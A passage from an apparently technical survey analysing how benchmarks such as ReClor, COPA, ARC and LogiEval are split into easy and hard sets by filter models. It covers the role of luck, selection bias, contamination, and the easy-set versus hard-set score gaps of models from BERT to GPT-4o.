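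The method closest to ReClor's comes from Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*. They divided the 500 test questions of COPA, a benchmark about cause and effect with two options per question. In one question, a woman hummed to herself, and the two possible causes are that she was in a good mood or that she was nervous. They trained RoBERTa on the options alone with three seeds, and its accuracy averaged 59.6%. The 190 questions it answered correctly in all three runs became the easy set, and the other 310 became the hard set. With two options, random guessing would get a question right in all three runs one time in eight, so this test is much more lenient than ReClor's. But COPA's easy set reflects only the cues that one model used, because it was not combined with easy sets from other models.

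Given the full question, BERT scored 83.9% on the easy COPA questions and 71.9% on the hard ones, while RoBERTa scored 91.6% and 85.3%. Kavumba and colleagues also scored three older methods that measure how strongly words are associated in large collections of text. These methods were not trained on COPA, so they could not have learned its cues from the training questions, but they also did better on the easy set, by 0.6 to 6.3 points. Only the largest difference was statistically significant, and only barely. Some of the easy questions may be easier for reasons unrelated to COPA's cues.

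### Filters that see the question

Some benchmark builders want to set aside questions that simple methods can answer, even if the options alone don't reveal the answer, so their filters use the question as well as the options.

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, did this for ARC, a set of 7,787 science questions from school tests. They used two programs, neither of which had to train on the questions. For each option, the first program searched a large collection of web text for a sentence resembling the question and the option together, then chose the option with the best match. The second measured how often words from the question and words from the option occur near each other:

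PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that the expressions x and y occur within 10 words of each other, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if x and y were unrelated. The program averaged this number over all pairs of expressions and chose the option with the highest average.

Questions that both programs got wrong form the Challenge Set of 2,590, and the other 5,197 form the Easy Set. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is in the Easy Set because many web sentences mention barometers and air pressure together. The Challenge Set includes "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The answer is luster, but "mineral" occurs more often with wrong options such as "hardness". Because the programs needed no training, Clark and colleagues could easily divide the training and development questions too.

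One experiment shows how closely a hard set is tied to its filter. The search program scored near zero on the Challenge Set because the set excludes every question the program got right. When the same program searched a different collection of text, its score rose to about the level of guessing.

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) called a reading question hard if a model scored zero on it when given only the first two words of the question, and if the passage sentence most similar to the question did not contain the right answer. They wanted to examine existing datasets and said they did not intend to create a new hard subset by removing the other questions.

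*LogiEval-Hard* departs furthest from ReClor's method because its filter model is given the full question, not just the options. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected 6,235 questions from the LSAT, the GMAT, China's civil-service exam and other tests. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small reasoning model, three times on each question. LogiEval-Hard consists of the 1,617 questions the model got wrong in most attempts.

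| Benchmark | What the filter sees | When a question counts as hard | Hard questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | Options | None of five models is right in all four runs | 560 | 440 |
| SNLI | Hypothesis | One word-based classifier is wrong | 33% | 67% |
| COPA | Options | One model is wrong in at least one of three runs | 310 | 190 |
| ARC | Question and options | A search program and a word-association program are both wrong | 2,590 | 5,197 |
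| LogiEval | Passage, question and options | One small reasoning model is wrong in most of three attempts | 1,617 | 4,618 |

Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a larger model, scored 80.77% on all of LogiEval but 37.97% on LogiEval-Hard. They concluded that a small model's failures reliably predict which questions larger models will find difficult. Their evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. They write that all models do badly on LogiEval-Hard but give results only for Gemini. They also state that Gemini failed 82.3% of the questions the small model failed, but its score of 37.97% means it failed about 62%.

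The difficulty also varies by question format. Gemini scored 65.40% on the 263 hard questions about analysing arguments, the LogiEval format most like ReClor. On the 982 hard questions about textual entailment, which usually have three possible answers, it scored 28.00%, which is lower than expected from guessing. This could be because models make similar mistakes or because some answer keys are wrong.

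Selecting the questions that a capable model gets wrong tends to collect questions with errors in the answer key. If 2% of LogiEval's keyed answers were wrong, about 125 questions would be affected. A good model would be marked wrong on most of them, and they could make up almost 8% of LogiEval-Hard. An answer-only filter concentrates such errors much less because it puts more than half of all questions in the hard set. With the same error rate, questions with wrong keys could make up at most 3.6% of ReClor's hard set.

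LogiEval-Hard also cannot separate the use of cues from reasoning. The small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, may have answered some of the other 4,618 questions by reasoning well and others by using cues, and the filter does not distinguish between them. If another model scores much lower on LogiEval-Hard than on the other questions, it has trouble with the same questions as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but this is not evidence that it relies on the wording of the options.

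## Checking how much of the split is luck

A question goes into ReClor's easy set if at least one filter model answers it correctly with all four seeds. Yu and colleagues expected this requirement to exclude nearly all lucky guesses, because a model guessing at random would meet it on only 0.39% of questions, or about 4 of the 1,000 in the test set.

This figure assumes that the four runs guess independently. But they all start from the same pre-trained BERT weights and train on the same questions. The seed changes only details such as the order of those questions. If BERT favors an option for a reason unrelated to the right answer, it may well choose that option in all four runs.

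### Three simple cases

The table compares three imaginary models with the real filter models. The calculations are simple arithmetic and do not come from the ReClor paper.

| How the runs behave | Accuracy of each run | Questions right in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every run guesses independently | 25% | 1,000 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 4 |
| Every run has a 43% chance on each question, independently of the other runs | 43% | 1,000 × 0.43⁴ ≈ 34 |
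| The model knows nothing useful but always repeats the same picks | 25% | 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 |
| ReClor's five filter models | 41.7% to 43.2% | 200 to 245 |

The real counts are close to 250, far above 4 and 34. A model with no useful information could always get just as many questions right, so a long list of such questions is not by itself evidence of cues.

The filter models' accuracy shows that the options contain real cues. A model without useful information averages 25% however similar its runs are, because repeating a guess doesn't make it more likely to be right. On 1,000 questions the standard error of that score is about 1.4 points, and all five filter models scored at least 12 standard errors above 25%. But their accuracy doesn't show which questions contain cues, and the easy set depends on knowing that.

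GPT-2 averaged 42.6% and answered 245 questions correctly in every run. Two very different explanations fit these figures. One is that cues gave it the answers to 235 questions and it guessed anew on the other 765 in each run. It would then get about 426 right per run and 238 right in every run, only 3 of them by luck.

The model may instead have always picked the same option on 450 questions, getting 238 right and 212 wrong. On the other 550, its picks varied and were right 34% of the time. This would give almost the same published figures, but the model could have gotten about 70 of the 245 questions right by luck.

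### How similar the runs are

Studies of other tasks suggest that runs with different seeds share many of their errors. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 language tasks. On WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68.4%. Two runs gave the same answer on 79.1% of items, compared with 57% if their errors had been independent. The dependence was weaker on COPA, the cause-and-effect benchmark, where two runs agreed on 67.6% of items, compared with 61% if their errors had been independent.

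*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two language models that had the same starting model and training procedure but different seeds. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, while pairs of different models averaged 0.24. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), all of twelve training runs were right on 92.0% of test items, and none was right on 1.8%. Two of the runs had error rates of 3.9%. Twelve independent runs with that rate would all have been right on about 62% of items. (These runs also differed in how much training data they used.)

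*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that accuracy varied between fully trained image classifiers about as much as it would if errors on each image were independent. Errors can be independent in this sense even when some images are much more likely to cause them than others, so the result doesn't show that the difference between easy and hard images is luck.

The same can happen with answer options. Suppose that on questions without cues, a model picks one favourite option 85% of the time and each other option 5% of the time. If the favourite is right on a quarter of these questions, the chance of four right answers is

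¼ × 0.85⁴ + ¾ × 0.05⁴ ≈ 13%

This is 33 times Yu and colleagues' figure, even though each run makes its choice independently.

A model that answers with a letter can also repeat a pick because it is biased toward that letter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Given only the options, Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the questions in one part of the exam. It scored 29.2%, because A was right on 29.0% of them. If a benchmark builder ran this model four times with the options in the same order, nearly every question whose answer is A would look easy.

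Changing the order of the options largely prevents this. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that letter preferences no longer affect guesses when a question counts as right only if the model is right in every rotation of the options. ReClor's filter models don't have this problem because they score each option separately, without its letter. Rotation does not help with a preference for an option's content.

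### A check with repeated wrong answers

A builder can estimate the number of lucky questions from the answers that the filter models have already given:

1. For one filter model, count the questions on which all runs chose the same wrong option.
2. Divide this number by three.
3. Compare the result with the number of questions on which all runs were right.

The check assumes that when a model repeats a pick without useful information, the pick is equally likely to be any of the four options. Three of them are wrong, so there should be three repeated wrong answers for every repeated right answer that was luck. Dividing the number of repeated wrong answers by three therefore estimates the number of lucky right ones. This works for both kinds of guessing in the table. Independent guessing gives about 12 repeated wrong answers and an estimate of 4, and a model that always repeats its picks gives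 750 and an estimate of 250.

The check would also distinguish between the two accounts of GPT-2, which predict about 9 and 216 repeated wrong answers. Yu and colleagues did not publish this count, but other researchers could get it for the 500 validation questions by retraining the filter models.

The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because some distractors are more tempting than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same distractor 87% of the time. The models in both studies had read the questions, so these figures do not show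 how tempting the distractors are without them.

Dividing by three overestimates the luck if distractors attract more than three-quarters of the uninformed picks. It underestimates the luck if one distractor is so weak that no model would choose it, because an uninformed pick then falls on one of three options, two of them wrong. In that case, the builder should divide by two.

An answer-only model unrelated to the filter models provides another check. If a share L of the easy set is there by luck, this model should get only a quarter of those questions right. Even if it answers all the others correctly, its score is at most 1 − 0.75L, so

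L ≤ (1 − score) / 0.75

Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly from the options alone in at least five of eight trials with shuffled options. GPT-5.6, also given only the options, then scored 78.9% on a sample of 200 removed questions. By this formula, at most about 28% of these questions were removed by luck.

For ReClor, the closest available figure is 69.5%, from the large version of RoBERTa. At that figure, up to 41% of the easy set, or about 180 questions, could be there by luck. This limit is uncertain because the smaller RoBERTa was one of the filter models, and the two may share arbitrary biases.

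### More filter models let in more luck

A question counts as easy if it meets the criterion with just one model, so each added model makes it more likely that a question counts as easy by luck. The table shows how many of 1,000 questions without cues would count as easy, using the earlier formula for independent models, 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is now the probability that a question meets the criterion with one model by luck alone.

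| Filter models | Every run guesses afresh | Each model repeats its picks on a fifth of questions | Each model always repeats its picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 53 | 250 |
| 2 | 8 | 103 | 438 |
| 5 (as in ReClor) | 19 | 239 | 763 |
| 10 | 38 | 421 | 944 |

Even if the guesses were truly independent, the expected number for ReClor's full procedure would be 19, not 4. The other columns probably overstate the growth, because different models are likely to share some arbitrary preferences, and the questions they get right by luck would then overlap.

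That possibility also weakens an argument for the easy set. The five filter models' lists overlap much more than independent lists would. Shared cues are a natural explanation, but shared arbitrary preferences could also explain the overlap, because they would make the models right and wrong on the same questions. Comparing the models' repeated wrong answers would help show how common such preferences are.

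### Why scores on the hard set can fall below chance

Suppose a filter model strongly prefers one option. If that option is right, the question goes into the easy set. If it is wrong, the question goes into the hard set unless another filter model always gets it right. The hard set therefore contains questions that misled the filter models, and an answer-only model with similar preferences can score below chance on it.

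In an extreme case, the split uses a single filter model that performs at chance and always gives the same answers. It puts 250 questions in the easy set and 750 in the hard set, then scores 100% on the easy set and 0% on the hard set. This is a 100-point gap, even though the questions contain no cues.

Now take another model that copies the filter model's pick on a share a of the questions and guesses on the rest:

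easy score = a + (1 − a)/4

hard score = (1 − a)/4

gap = a

A model that copies a tenth of the filter model's picks would thus show a gap of 10 points without using any cue.

ReClor's scores fit this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose smaller versions were all filter models, scored 21.3%, 22.5% and 24.6% on the hard set when given only the answer options. The standard error at chance (25%) is about 1.8 points, so only BERT's score is at least two standard errors below chance.

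Ovcharov's larger set leaves much less doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% on the 8,128 questions that the filter kept when shown only the options, with a standard error of less than half a percentage point. Models that more often chose the same options as Haiku tended to have larger score gaps between the removed and kept questions. The correlation across twelve models was 0.89, but it fell to 0.58 without the model that nearly always answered A.

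GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku less than any other model that was actually using the options, and it scored 51.5% on the kept questions without seeing what they asked. The set cleaned with Haiku therefore still contained many cues that GPT-5.6 could use.

Yu and colleagues used filter models to form ReClor's easy and hard sets, so any model that resembles those filter models should show some gap between the sets, though other models need not. A Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network that learned little from the training questions, scored 26.4% on the easy set and 27.5% on the hard set. The published results do not show how much of a fine-tuned model's gap comes from this selection effect.

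### Are test sets chosen by model failure fair?

Other benchmarks also select questions that models get wrong, and the resulting scores may not be fair to all models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models and four datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. They used each model in turn as a filter. Simple classifiers tried to label each item from the model's internal representation of it, and items that the classifiers usually got right were removed. The representation covered the whole item, not just the part that shouldn't reveal the answer by itself.

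Stronger filters left items that were harder for every model. On MultiNLI, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% on the set left by one of the strongest filters. The models' ranking also changed with the filter. Apart from the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pre-trained model, and none rose.

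Some of the reordering may be noise, because close scores easily change order. The stronger filters also kept more items that the human annotators had disagreed on, and Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Faulty answers are a known problem in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), whose contributors could submit only questions that leading models had failed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions found 16 with official answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

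*Humanity's Last Exam* allowed for lucky guesses by letting a multiple-choice question pass even if one model got it right. If four models guess at random among four options, there is a 32% chance that all of them miss and a 74% chance that at most one is right. Without the allowance, lucky guesses would have excluded many questions that no model could really answer.

Suppose a benchmark keeps only the questions that fewer than a set number of models on a panel answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that being on the panel can lower a model's score on the kept questions or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Replacing a panel member with an outside model changes the selection only for borderline questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Any question kept because of the member's answer is one it got wrong, and any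 question removed because of its answer is one it got right.

The proof covers only the answers used for the selection. ReClor's filter models answered again with the passage, and their scores on those answers could in principle rise or fall. Li measured such indirect effects on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Members of eight-model panels lost about 4 points on the answers used for selection and 1.2 points on answers to reworded versions of the same tasks. When half the panel came from one model family, related models outside the panel lost 0.7 points. These figures compare two versions of a kept set, so they do not estimate ReClor's gap between kept and removed questions.

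Li also examined MMLU-Pro, whose builders removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models had answered correctly. On the surviving original questions, five of these models scored on average 1.7 points lower than expected from comparable models not used in the filtering. Llama-2-13b, whose family supplied half of the panel, lost 5.4 points, but one model gained slightly. A later human review also removed questions, so the filter may not be the only cause.

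Of the 2,775 possible pairs among 75 models, 261 ranked in a different order on the surviving questions than on the full set, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections of questions. Nearly all the excess involved models scoring close to chance. Among models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random selections. Small differences between models scoring near 25% on ReClor's hard set are similarly weak evidence of which model is better.

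### Reducing luck and selection effects

Benchmark builders can reduce the selection effect by filtering items with models from a different family than the ones they want to score. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) used three small models to sort items by difficulty, then checked the levels on other models. The items that were hard for the small models were also relatively hard for the others.

Models from different developers can still make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. Ovcharov recommends filtering with models from several companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain. Under ReClor's rule, this would also put more questions in the easy set by luck. A builder could instead require models from two families to be right in every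 run. If each model is right in every run by luck on 5.3% of questions, as in the middle column of the table above, two independent models would both be right by luck on only 0.3%.

A builder who also wants to score the filter models can use cross-fitting, so that no model is scored on questions it helped select. The builder uses one group of models to select questions for scoring the other group, then swaps the groups. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) does this with two groups that have no developers in common and averages the two results. For ReClor, the lists from GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet could define the split for scoring BERT and RoBERTa, and vice versa. Yu and colleagues could do this without any new filter runs.

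A graded cue score would avoid the sharp boundary between easy and hard. It could be the average probability that answer-only models assign to the right option, taken over all models and runs. A score well above 0.25 suggests that the options point to the right answer, and a score well below 0.25 suggests that they point to a wrong one. Plotting a model's accuracy against this score would separate the kinds of question that the hard set now mixes.

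*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) used a related measure to select test items. The researchers trained two models on 80% of the items, measured their loss on the rest and repeated this with five different splits. They then kept the items with the highest average loss. The same method would give cue scores for ReClor's training questions without testing any model on questions it had trained on. But the averaged scores could still reflect arbitrary preferences rather than real cues, so a builder would still need to check for repeated wrong answers.

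Another option is to make hard items without selecting them by model failure. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven language models that judge which of two answers is better. One hard set contained the 245 items that at least one of the seven had misjudged, so it was biased against them. For a second set, another model added a small flaw to the better answer and some correct statements to the worse one. This worked in 139 of 288 attempts, and the items were chosen without using the seven models' errors.

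## Scoring a model on both sets

ReClor's scoring server takes a model's answers and returns its accuracy on the whole test and on each of the two sets. To interpret these figures, a reader also needs the model's answer-only score and an estimate of chance error. RoBERTa-large is a good worked example because Yu and colleagues scored it with and without the passage.

### What to report

| What RoBERTa-large sees | Easy | Hard | Overall | Gap (points) | Difference in log-odds |
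|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 69.5% | 22.5% | 43.2% | 47.0 ± 2.8 | 2.06 ± 0.14 |
| Question and options | 72.0% | 25.2% | 45.8% | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 2.04 ± 0.14 |
| Passage, question and options | 75.5% | 40.0% | 55.6% | 35.5 ± 2.9 | 1.53 ± 0.14 |

The accuracies come from the ReClor paper. The last two columns are calculated from them, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

Adding the passage and question together raises accuracy by 6 points on the easy set and 17.5 points on the hard set. Adding the question alone raises it by only 2.5 and 2.7 points, so most of the gain comes from the passage. Yu and colleagues suggest that the question alone helps little because many questions use stock wording, such as asking which option most strengthens the argument.

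The gap between easy and hard scores is largest when the model is given only the options, so a large gap may mean that the model is ignoring the passage rather than misreading it.

Since the sizes of the sets are known, anyone can turn the percentages back into counts. With the full input, RoBERTa answered 332 of 440 easy questions and 224 of 560 hard ones correctly. If E and H are the two accuracies, written as fractions, the standard error of the gap is

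√( E(1 − E)/440 + H(1 − H)/560 )

For RoBERTa this is 2.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 30 to 41 points.

The gap in points has one drawback: it has to shrink as a model approaches 100% on both sets. The difference in log-odds does not have this ceiling. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is 332/108 = 3.07 on the easy set and 224/336 = 0.67 on the hard set. The difference in log-odds is

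ln(3.07) − ln(0.67) = 1.53

This means that the odds of a right answer are 4.6 times as high on the easy set. The standard error is the square root of the sum of four fractions, one for each count:

√( 1/332 + 1/108 + 1/224 + 1/336 ) = 0.14

Both standard errors measure only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, not the differences between training runs, which can be just as large. A careful report would give the mean and spread of scores over several seeds.

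### What "inflated" can mean

The estimate of how much cues inflate a model's score depends on what the score is compared with. RoBERTa's overall accuracy of 55.6% is 15.6 points higher than its accuracy on the hard set. Measuring inflation by this gap assumes that the hard set is a fair sample of questions without cues. The gap probably overstates the inflation, because the way hard questions are selected can itself lower scores on them.

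RoBERTa scored 43.2% from the options alone, which is 18.2 points above chance. With the full input, it scored 30.6 points above chance. The options alone could therefore account for about 60% of that lead, but the model may not have relied on them that much, because it may have reasoned its way to some answers that it could also have guessed from the options.

A simple calculation combines the two scores. Suppose that a model works out a share r of the questions from the passage and answers the rest as an answer-only model would, with accuracy a. Then

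score = r + (1 − r)a

r = (score − a) / (1 − a)

For RoBERTa, r is 19% on the easy set and 23% on the hard set. If this account is right, the passage helps about equally often in both sets, and the 35-point gap comes from questions the model answers without it. A model that worked out 22% of all questions and guessed at random on the rest would score about 41%, so cues would have inflated the overall score by about 14 points.

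The calculation assumes that RoBERTa uses cues in the answer options whenever its reasoning fails, and that its reasoning succeeds equally often whether or not those cues reveal the answer. The published accuracies are not enough to confirm either assumption.

### The first scores

Only the weaker models, GPT and GPT-2, scored near chance on the hard set. GPT scored 23.8% and GPT-2 scored 27.0%, both within about one standard error of the 25% expected by chance. BERT-large scored 32.3%, while RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large scored 40.0% and 40.5%, both more than eight standard errors above chance. Yu and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2020 that leading models scored near chance on the hard set, and *KDASO* (2026), a paper on using AI to assign legal liability, still describes them that way.

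Judged on the easy set alone, the pre-trained models looked about equally good, with scores between 71.1% and 75.7% on the full input. BERT-large scored slightly higher on it without the passage (72.7%) than with the passage (72.0%), although the passage raised its hard-set score by 12 points.

In the same paper, Yu and colleagues narrowed the gap by first training the models on RACE, a much larger set of school exam questions, and then fine-tuning them on ReClor as before. RoBERTa-large rose from 75.5% to 78.9% on the easy set and from 40.0% to 54.3% on the hard set. All six models trained this way gained between 6 and 14 points on the hard set, while their easy scores changed by no more than 3.4 points in either direction.

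RACE probably improved the models' reading rather than their reasoning about arguments. Yu and colleagues examined XLNet-large in detail and found the clearest hard-set gains on questions about a passage's main point and about which statement it best supports. They suggest that these types need less logical reasoning than others and that RACE may contain similar questions. Hard-set scores therefore depend on reading skill as well as logical reasoning.

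### Systems built for logical reasoning

Over the next three years, several groups added logical-reasoning methods to existing language models. Their results show that separate scores on the easy and hard sets can provide information that overall accuracy doesn't.

DAGN, from 2021, splits the text into clauses at words such as "because" and "if", then links the clauses in a graph. It scored 75.9% on the easy set and 44.5% on the hard set. *Discourse-Aware Graph Networks for Textual Logical Reasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) improved the design and reached 79.1% and 46.8%. Replacing the links between clauses with random ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points on both sets, so if the links help with logic, they help with it on the easy questions too.

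LReasoner, from Microsoft Research Asia, looks for if-then statements in the passage and adds those that follow from them. For example, it derives "if not A, then not C" from "if not A, then not B" and "if not B, then not C". It also trains on passages whose logic has been altered. Its published scores were 81.4% on the easy set and 47.5% on the hard set, a gap of 34 points, about the same as plain RoBERTa's. Huang and colleagues also list another team's reproduction of the system, which scored 77.6% and 43.1%. Overall accuracy differs by 4 points between the two results, as much as many of the improvements that papers in this period reported.

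Before fine-tuning, MERIt trains the model on Wikipedia text to tell logically consistent pairs of statements from inconsistent ones. With RoBERTa as its base, it scored 79.6% on the easy set and about 46% on the hard set.

Logiformer (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is built on RoBERTa and uses two graphs, one for causal links between clauses and one for sentences that share words. It scored 79.1% on the easy set and 51.3% on the hard set. Its hard-set score was the best of these RoBERTa systems, but the reason is not clear. When the researchers stopped the model from using the causal links to direct its attention, the hard-set score rose slightly, to 52.7%, and the easy-set score fell by 2 points.

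The largest improvement came from a better base model. In *IDOL*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) hid logical words such as "therefore" and "however" in Wikipedia passages and trained models to identify the type of word that was missing. IDOL scored 63.9% overall when built on RoBERTa and 80.6% when built on DeBERTa, a newer and larger model. The DeBERTa version scored 87.7% on the easy set and 75.0% on the hard set, compared with 84.0% and 68.4% for DeBERTa without IDOL's extra training.

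The IDOL paper also reproduces the top of ReClor's public leaderboard as of January 2023, where two entries had almost the same overall accuracy:

| Leaderboard entry | Overall | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Model | 79.2% | 91.8% | 69.3% | 22.5 |
| MERIt | 79.3% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 10.6 |

The gaps differ by 12 points, about three and a half standard errors if the two systems' errors are independent. Overall accuracy does not distinguish the two systems.

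### Large language models in 2024

Wang and colleagues also published a table in 2024 that covers newer models. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning, giving each three worked examples with written-out reasoning. They also fine-tuned three smaller open models, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, on ReClor and on extra questions they produced by having GPT-4 rewrite ReClor's passages. These three models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), learned to analyse every option in writing before choosing one.

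The next table sets their results beside the earlier ones. Scores for the three smaller models are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Fine-tuned on ReClor | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2020) | Yes | 73.0% | 23.8% | 49.2 ± 2.8 | 2.16 ± 0.15 |
| RoBERTa-large (2020) | Yes | 75.5% | 40.0% | 35.5 ± 2.9 | 1.53 ± 0.14 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on RACE first (2020) | Yes | 78.9% | 54.3% | 24.6 ± 2.9 | 1.14 ± 0.14 |
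| DAGN (2021) | Yes | 75.9% | 44.5% | 31.4 ± 2.9 | 1.37 ± 0.14 |
| LReasoner with RoBERTa (2021) | Yes | 81.4% | 47.5% | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 1.57 ± 0.15 |
| Logiformer (2022) | Yes | 79.1% | 51.3% | 27.8 ± 2.9 | 1.28 ± 0.14 |
| IDOL with DeBERTa (2023) | Yes | 87.7% | 75.0% | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B (2024) | Yes | 66.1% | 52.7% | 13.4 ± 3.1 | 0.56 ± 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B (2024) | Yes | 78.8% | 65.2% | 13.6 ± 2.8 | 0.69 ± 0.15 |
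| LLaMA3-8B (2024) | Yes | 77.3% | 66.0% | 11.3 ± 2.8 | 0.56 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 (2024) | No | 61.8% | 55.4% | 6.5 ± 3.1 | 0.27 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | No | 90.5% | 88.4% | 2.1 ± 1.9 | 0.22 ± 0.21 |

GPT-4o's gap of 2.1 points is about one standard error from zero. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 6 points, so the model may have a small gap or none.

A ceiling effect can explain only part of the narrowing of the gap. If GPT-4o had the same overall accuracy of 89.3% but RoBERTa's log-odds difference of 1.53, it would have scored about 96% on the easy set and 84% on the hard set. High accuracy alone would have reduced the gap from 35 points to 12, but the actual gap was 2 points. The log-odds difference fell from 1.53 to 0.22, a drop of about five standard errors.

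DAGN, LLaMA2-7B and GPT-3.5 had nearly the same overall accuracy (58.3%, 58.6% and 58.2%), but the gaps between their easy-set and hard-set accuracy were 31, 13 and 6 points, respectively. All three were about equally far from the ceiling, so distance from the ceiling doesn't explain why their gaps differ.

### Why the gap shrank

Wang and colleagues attribute the older models' large gaps to shortcuts and their own models' smaller gaps to written-out reasoning. Better reasoning must be part of the explanation, at least for GPT-4o. Cues that the filter models could use reliably help little on the hard set, and GPT-4o answered 495 of the 560 questions there correctly, so unless it remembered the answers, it must have worked most of them out.

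GPT-3.5 scored 14 points lower than RoBERTa on the easy set and 15 points higher on the hard set, and the gap between its two scores was only a fifth as large. Since it was hardly better overall, better reasoning does not explain the smaller gap. The likelier reason is that GPT-3.5 had not been fine-tuned on ReClor, so it had less opportunity to learn which kinds of option tend to be right.

Huang and colleagues isolated this factor much better. They trained RoBERTa-large on LogiQA, the benchmark from China's civil-service exam, and tested it on ReClor without any ReClor training. They did the same with their graph system, then trained that system further on ReClor.

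| Model | Training questions | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | LogiQA | 41.8% | 35.5% | 6.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | ReClor | 75.5% | 40.0% | 35.5 |
| Graph system | LogiQA | 46.6% | 38.2% | 8.4 |
| Graph system | LogiQA, then ReClor | 77.7% | 37.9% | 39.9 |

Training on ReClor instead of LogiQA raised RoBERTa's score by 34 points on the easy set but by only 4 on the hard set. For the graph system, adding ReClor training raised the easy score by 31 points and left the hard score unchanged. Training on ReClor's 4,638 questions helped these models almost only on questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

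The gaps after LogiQA training may also be small because RoBERTa scored only 38.3% overall, and a model that guesses on most questions cannot have a large gap. This floor effect does not apply to GPT-3.5, which had the same log-odds difference (0.27) at a much higher accuracy.

LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B were also fine-tuned on ReClor, but their gaps were less than half of RoBERTa's, so fine-tuning does not fully explain the gap either. Mistral-7B matched Logiformer on the easy set and beat it by 14 points on the hard set. The three smaller models had gaps of 12 to 13 points even without the extra training questions, so those questions were not the main reason for the difference. The remaining explanations are stronger base models and writing out an analysis before answering. Wang and colleagues did not train the models to answer directly, so their results cannot separate the two.

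### Exam questions in the training data

The training data of large language models may also include ReClor's questions. Yu and colleagues collected the questions from open websites and books. Students also discuss many LSAT questions and their official answers online, so those answers are available even though ReClor's own answer file is secret.

If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions in each set, the gap between its two scores shrinks to (1 − m) times what it would otherwise be. A model that scores equally well on both sets may therefore do so partly because it memorised answers.

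There is some evidence about the LSAT, though not about ReClor itself. *Lost in the Logic* (2024) recounts that OpenAI tested GPT-4 on LSAT questions, disclosed that 39% of them had been in the model's training data, and concluded that this had not substantially affected the overall results. The paper also tested models on the exam's logic games, puzzles about ordering and grouping. It assumed that a model that has memorised a question should do better when the options are in their original order, and concluded that contamination had little effect on those puzzles.

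If GPT-4o had memorised 39% of ReClor's test questions and answered all of them correctly, it would still have needed to answer about 81% of the other hard questions correctly to score 88.4% on the hard set. The gap between easy and hard questions would have been 3.4 points on the unmemorised questions, instead of 2.1. Memorisation on this scale would therefore have only a small effect on the score and the gap. Memorisation alone could shrink a gap of 35.5 points to 2.1 only if it covered 94% of the questions.

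Yu and colleagues shuffled ReClor's answer options, so remembering the right letter from the original exam would not help a model, though remembering the text of the right option would. They also deleted one wrong option from each question. A researcher could test whether a model has seen the original question by showing it the remaining four options and asking for the missing one. If the model reproduced that option word for word, it would almost certainly have seen the original.

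### How people did

The claim that the easy set is easy only for models is based on a small study. Yu and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the test set, divided them into ten tests and gave each to a different graduate student. The students averaged 63.0% overall, 57.1% on the easy questions and 67.2% on the hard ones.

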